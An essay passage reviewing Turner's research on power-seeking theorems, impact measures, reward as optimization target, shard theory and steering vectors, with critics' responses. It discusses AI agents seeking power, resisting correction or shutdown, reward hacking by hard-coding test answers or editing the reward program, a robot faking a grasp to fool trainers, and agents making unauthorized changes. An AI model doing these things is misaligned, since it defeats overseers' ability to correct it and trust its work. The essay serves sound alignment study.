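Turner at first made the more general claim that agents tend to seek out states that give them more control over the future. He softened this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* because one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological", since both sides of an equation depended on the same variable. He still thought there was a good chance that the general theorem existed.

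The published paper contains a counterexample. In a small environment, the move that leads to more POWER (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward draws, because it is a detour for the rest. Turner gave an informal version on AXRP. If you could teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, spending a moment upgrading your teleporter to include that place would give you more power. But for almost any destination, going there immediately would be better.

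The theorems also don't cover taking power from others. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Turner and Jacob Stavrianos had preliminary results for games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Two bad chess players, for example, can both have the power to win, since either could beat the other by playing perfectly. As they improve, this spare power disappears. Turner had no formal result for the more realistic case in which an invention can make everybody more capable.

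### Agents that are not optimal

Because real agents are rarely optimal, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement turns every setting that favors the first set into one that favors the second. If n such rearrangements always produce different settings, then at least n times as many settings favor the second set as the first. The 2021 theorems gave no such multiple.

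The procedure doesn't need to have goals. In one of their examples, a setting runs from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man runs into the ghost at 1 and survives at every other value. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival, so five times as many settings lead to survival. A procedure that runs into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also analyzed Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player searches a temple for treasure. Suppose the designers reward the agent for the items it holds at the end. The first room has a key, and a sword lies farther on. If keys are worth more than swords, the agent can stay in the first room. If the designers swap the two rewards, it has to leave, as long as its learning algorithm is good enough to find the sword. An older algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can retarget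 it to the rest of the temple.

They inferred that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and speculated that sufficiently advanced ones would train agents to seek power in the real world. The proofs for this one game took several pages, so it would be hard to write similar proofs for a realistic training process.

The results also depend on what the goals are about. Turner told AXRP that when goals can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, as many goals favor going left as going right, at least in a deterministic world, so the tendency to keep options open disappears. There is a strong tendency to keep options open when goals depend only on what the agent observes.

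### From counting goals to predicting behavior

We can't infer which policies training produces from a statement about most reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem: designers try to write good reward functions, so some rearrangements of them are likelier than others. They added that it might still be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replied that this difficulty needs its own argument. A result that ignores designers' judgment shows at most that designers should use judgment when choosing a reward function.

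Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. But he was not likely to have such values in the first place, and adding more possible crimes hardly makes his having them more likely.

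This seems right as a criticism of the theorems. Thorstad also believes that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. That is an empirical claim, and he offers little evidence for this sort of optimism. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do given the opportunity.

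In another of his examples, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where all it does is count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so the designers have an easy way to make the agent harmless. The objection that a smart agent would regard all these states as much the same would also undermine the argument about shutdown, because that argument relied on counting states.

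Filan's question about the game-over screen exposed the same weakness, because the result depended on how finely the model divided up the endings. Turner listed a related problem as future work. Realistic goals usually depend on features of the world, such as how many keys the agent holds, and rearranging the rewards may produce a goal that no combination of those features can express.

### Is power useful, and would agents pursue it?

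Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires would tend to favor. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the agent's current desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such.

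The bias towards having more choices fits Turner's theorems, but Gallow objects to calling it a bias towards power. If power means being able to pursue your ends with no downside, it is useful by definition, but the same is true of free birthday candles. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take more effort to consider and may make other people resentful. POWER doesn't quite match either definition. It is an average of attainable reward, and the theorems prove its connection with options. The ideal agents in those theorems need no effort to consider more options, but real agents do.

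Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. By analogy, he finds money useful for many of his goals but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He thinks the result about shutdown does little to show that agents would want to disempower humanity, and mostly helps explain why an agent that already wanted to would be hard to stop.

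*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a partial defense against Gallow and Thorstad's earlier paper. The existing theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, whereas Tarsney allows any preferences over final outcomes. He still finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases the theory makes no prediction.

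The theory predicts more for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An option that would let an agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's goal. The theory is therefore most informative about the situation that people worried about AI takeover have in mind. Tarsney was defending only one premise of their argument, and he was unsure whether it would be hard to reliably remove power-seeking tendencies from AI agents.

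### Turner's later verdicts

In 2021, Turner said on AXRP that the first paper should not, by itself, significantly change anyone's view of the risk from real AI. He thought perhaps a handful of people had changed their minds significantly because of it. Some alignment researchers had believed that agents always tend to seek power, and they became suspicious of his model because it showed otherwise.

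He went further in his dissertation, writing that most agents' goals conflict with ours and that his theorems therefore suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The theorems don't support that conclusion on their own, because they count goals without predicting which ones an agent will have.

By mid-2022 Turner wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, asked him why, since the work seemed useful to her. He replied that it was "more useful than nothing", but asked her to imagine someone looking back and saying that alignment might not have been solved without it. He didn't think that sounded realistic.

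Krakovna thought other researchers might use Turner's formal definitions to build systems that had no incentive to seek power, or that sought it only within safe limits. She also thought the work helped convince machine learning researchers that alignment is hard. She had often referred DeepMind colleagues to the first paper, especially those in reinforcement learning, because a formal NeurIPS paper suited them much better than Stephen Omohundro's 2008 essay on the basic drives of AI systems.

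In October 2024 Turner wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but felt conflicted about the two papers. Both treat reward as the agent's goal, an assumption he no longer accepted. This criticism applies less to the 2022 paper, because its central theorem requires only that changing the settings changes the outcome, and the paper already acknowledges in a footnote that trained agents need not optimize reward. He said he sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, because he worried that it misled people into thinking optimal policies are useful in practice for forecasting whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents. Krakovna had been recommending it to people who train agents with reinforcement learning.

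## Why did Turner reject impact measures in 2022, and what did shard theory change?

Turner finished his doctorate in mid-2022 and published a long account of what he thought he had done wrong, *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022). He wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier", and that AUP was "pointless for AGI alignment". He still admired the SafeLife result and still thought *Reframing Impact* was right about what people mean by impact. Most of the retrospective is about his own conduct, and he gave his technical reasons only in the comments.

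### Comfortable problems

Turner wrote that he had kept to comfortable work with clear boundaries because "it felt good to knock out new theorems". In the summer of 2019, Filan had suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt he didn't know enough and decided to read more papers first, which he later called a rationalization. He had also worried about upvotes and leaving himself open to criticism.

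Turner changed direction in spring 2022, after Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, came to him with an odd question about why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves (stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains). They know the circuits exist, and evolution can't have prepared them for this particular temptation. If researchers understood why people still care about their friends and their work, they might be able to reproduce that in AI. Turner put the chance that this was a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment at about 5%, which he thought was high enough to risk looking silly.

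After finding this new source of hope, he became more pessimistic about AUP and several other approaches, even though his new understanding "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to them. He suspected that he had never had much hope for them and could admit it only now that he had hope for something else. He gave a more substantive reason in a later comment. Much alignment research treats writing down a good objective and getting a trained system to adopt it as separate problems, and he had come to think that this division was often a mistake.

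The reasons Turner gave that concern his own conduct are not evidence against AUP, because research chosen for bad reasons can still teach us something useful. People can also have bad reasons for abandoning a topic.

### The technical reasons

When a reader asked Turner why he called AUP pointless, he gave what he described as an off-the-cuff answer. His main objection was that nobody knows how a reward scheme becomes a stable motivation inside a trained system. Designers can penalize breaking vases during training, but they want a system that reliably avoids breaking vases and also avoids becoming one that breaks them. Turner thought that anyone who knew how to get that result could probably do much more exciting things than limit an AI's impact.

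He added that even a working impact measure might not be enough, because he wanted AI that could carry out a "pivotal act" or at least something very important. A pivotal act is one that changes the world enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example is melting the specialized chips that AI runs on. Turner also expected the penalty to make systems much less competitive.

The objection about motivation was the main new one. Turner had already worried about competition in February 2020 and kept working on impact measures, and Shah had long doubted that a low-impact agent could do much. The motivation objection applies to every method that works by choosing a reward function, so it doesn't make AUP worse than its rivals.

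One commenter, who had praised AUP in published papers, replied that it was still "a useful and welcome tool". The commenter saw real cases where adding the penalty would make a system more aligned, and suspected that Turner's verdict depended on his interest in pivotal acts. The two were using different standards. The SafeLife agents did less damage when trained with the penalty, and nobody needed to know what it had changed inside them. Designers of an AI that could overpower people would need to know whether its caution would last, and they could not safely test this. Krakovna, who had also moved on from impact measures, agreed that they were not very useful for alignment, "apart from deconfusion".

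### What reward does during training

Turner developed the objection about motivation in an essay of July 2022, "Reward is not the optimization target", which grew out of his conversations with Pope. Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximize reward. Turner thought this was a mistake about what reward does, at least for a common family of training methods called policy gradients. In one of the simplest, REINFORCE, each update to the agent's network is

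Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the network's weights, π(a|s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, and G is the total reward that followed. The last factor is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The learning rate, α, sets the general size of the updates, and G scales each one. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The formula doesn't require the network to represent G, let alone pursue it.

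Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. When the robot is rewarded, its network is probably processing information about trash, so the updates strengthen computations like "if there is trash in view, grab it". Later the robot becomes smart enough to work out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to put trash away. Its existing motivations are about trash, so it has no reason to press the button.

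Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, even if agents that want reward should get the most, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for spreading genes without producing animals that care about spreading genes.

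Some theorems also show that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner argued that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If the theorems applied to you, and a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, you would eventually learn to go there and take it. The theorems assume that the agent explores enough to discover such rewards, but a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

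Turner didn't rule out agents that care about reward. Some people seem to, and if someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward can strengthen that thought too. He expected such motives to be secondary in most agents. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of the textbook description than as a forecast, because we can't use it to predict which of the many things that accompany reward an agent will come to want. In 2018, Soares had used the same fact about evolution as a reason to worry.

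### What this did to the earlier work

AUP was an attempt to write a reward function that a very capable agent could maximize without causing a disaster. A perfect maximizer of that function might find Armstrong's loophole and build his second robot, the one that teleports to the button. Turner and his critics had spent much of 2018 to 2020 arguing about this kind of agent, but training might never produce one. If it doesn't, the loophole doesn't show that a trained agent would build the second robot, and closing it wouldn't show that a trained agent was safe.

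Turner now advised people to stop looking for objectives that are "safe to maximize" and instead ask how to grow good patterns of thought inside the agent. An AUP penalty could still be useful as one more training signal, and designers would have to find out which habits it strengthened.

The power-seeking theorems relied on the same view of reward. On a web page where he lists his mistakes, Turner writes that he spent thousands of hours on those theorems before he noticed the problem. He has also put a warning at the top of the February 2020 essay on his website, calling its treatment of reward functions a misconception "that can seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works".

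### Do trained models pursue reward?

Some readers disputed the argument. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong user asked for proofs or experiments to help settle a dispute between Turner and gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern had argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward. The clearest cases are algorithms that predict how much reward each plan would bring and then choose the best one. Another critic of the essay called policy gradients an "irrelevant" class of algorithms, and thought that a language model could also optimize reward because it learns to imitate human planners from human text. Developers have used policy gradients to train language models, so "irrelevant" is too strong, but the point about human text is harder to dismiss.

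Turner later conceded something close to it. In 2022 he had argued that reward is unlikely to become an agent's main goal because the agent has no idea of reward early in training, when its motivations are forming. But a language model learns about reward in its first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. In 2025 Turner withdrew his earlier argument and said he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022. He also worried that models learn the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and then act that way.

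Turner did not accept that "reward hacking", which language models were often doing by then, had refuted him. People use the term for two behaviours. In the first, a model earns reward in a way nobody intended, for example by writing in the answers that a coding test expects instead of solving the problem. In the second, a model tries to increase the reward itself, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. Turner thought almost all the observed cases were of the first type, whereas his essay had been about the second. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did this in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

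That is good evidence about one model in one setting, but the experiment dates from 2024 and models have become far more capable since. It is also hard to tell what motivates a model. Turner pointed out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely, repeating a pattern from its training text, using reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. He therefore described a result that would count against his view. After ordinary training, a model that could either get more reward or finish the task, but not both, would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, on many kinds of task. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself. He predicted that this would not happen spontaneously.

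The model's motive matters less for the problem that impact measures were meant to solve. A model that hard-codes the test answers exploits something its designers left out of the reward function, whether or not it cares about reward.

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner began their positive proposal with an account of human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner had become a postdoc, summarized this account in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes values as influences on a person's decisions that become active in particular situations. Pope and Turner called these influences shards and thought that reinforcement forms them.

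They gave the example of a baby who likes juice, which *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells. The taste triggers a reward in the baby's brain, which strengthens whatever the baby just did, such as grabbing the juice pouch. Later rewards strengthen moving around to find the pouch, and then working out where it might be. Over time these habits form a juice shard, which influences the child's behavior strongly when juice is nearby and little otherwise. The child also develops other shards, such as ones concerned with friends and play. When several are active, each makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and their combined influence determines what the child does.

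If trained AI is similar, there may be no single goal for designers to get exactly right. The catastrophic convergence conjecture was about agents with a single goal. In shard theory, an agent could have some bad motivations and still give real weight to human welfare, and Turner thought such an imperfect mixture could be acceptable. AUP is meant to restrain an agent whose goal is probably wrong, whereas shard theory suggests using reinforcement to develop better motivations.

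One LessWrong commenter asked why this wouldn't teach an AI to deceive its trainers. Trainers had already seen a robot gripper earn approval by moving in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be holding an object. Turner replied that rewarding an AI for something that happened to mislead people doesn't necessarily strengthen a tendency to deceive. That is true, but it doesn't tell a trainer what the reward *would* strengthen. Turner's main objection to AUP was that nobody knew how rewards become stable motivations, and shard theory had not yet answered that question for AI. He said only that he had some ideas about how it happens in people and how it might be done for AI.

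Another critic thought that nearly all of shard theory's true claims were already in the research literature, mostly in work on how the brain predicts its surroundings, and that the new vocabulary made this literature harder to find. This critic thought the theory's new claims were mostly confused. Others were more enthusiastic, but one supporter said the theory would need a precise mathematical definition before it could make specific predictions.

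### A mouse in a maze

In early 2023 Turner and several colleagues looked for shard-like goals in a real network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) describes their study of a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When Turner and his colleagues put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

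The team took about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two, and tried to predict its choice from three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- from the cheese to the square where the routes divided, in a straight line;
- between the same two points, in steps along the path.

They predicted correctly 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. They concluded that the network had more than one goal and that the situation affected which one it pursued.

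The mouse's behavior fits better with a cheese-seeking habit that becomes stronger when cheese appears nearby than with a single fixed goal. A fixed goal could explain part of it, since an agent that valued both places and disliked long walks would also choose the cheese more often when it was close. But such an agent should care about the number of steps, and straight-line distance helped to predict the mouse's choice even after the team controlled for the number of steps.

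The team then found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. They could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values to a large positive number, after which the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. This method did not work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in ways the team had not found.

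The experiment is good evidence that one small network had several goals that depended on the situation, as shard theory would predict. It doesn't show that larger systems are similar, or that trainers can choose which goals will form.

### Steering vectors

One of the maze experiments led to most of Turner's next two years of work. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then tended to ignore the cheese. Turner called the difference a "cheese vector", and after seeing it work on only a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that the same technique would be a big deal for language models. His team later changed the tone of a language model's writing by adding the difference between its internal activity for "Love" and for "Hate". Researchers call a difference used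 this way a steering vector.

At Google DeepMind, Turner hoped to use steering vectors to make Gemini models more truthful. He thought of truthfulness as a mode that a model had already learned but didn't always activate strongly, much like a shard. On an early version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. On the next version, they did no better than written instructions, and the team ended the project. In January 2025 Turner counted this as slight evidence against both shard theory and his understanding of how models work. The evidence does seem slight, since good instructions may have activated the same mode.

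In October 2024 Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but wished he had called it the "shard frame" and stated its claims more precisely. He found it harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be than a person's or a maze-solving network's. He and Pope had spent so long explaining the basic ideas that they never got far into the parts he considered interesting. Turner had moved to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because he was tired of arguing on LessWrong.

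### Impact measures after language models

Turner also looked back on impact measures in October 2024. He had expected advanced AI to take longer to arrive and to come from robotics and agents trained in simulated games. Developers instead built systems that learned human concepts from language, which made his old examples seem "quaint". He found it hard to imagine that a robot running on a language model would understand that you wanted a clean room and still smash your vases to finish faster. It might break them by accident, because it failed to predict the effects of its actions.

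He wrote that the low-impact work "has not yet mattered" for AGI, but that AUP might one day help train language-model agents to check with people before doing anything drastic. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since adapted AUP's penalty for overseeing AI agents. Other recent work mentions AUP mainly for contrast. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), on neural networks that learn to care for others, notes that AUP protects the agent's own options, whereas the paper's method limits harm suffered by the one receiving care.

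Turner also suggested a simpler approach, in which the agent might check in with you if you just asked it to. The unauthorized changes in the 2026 office-task benchmark give some reason to doubt that it would.
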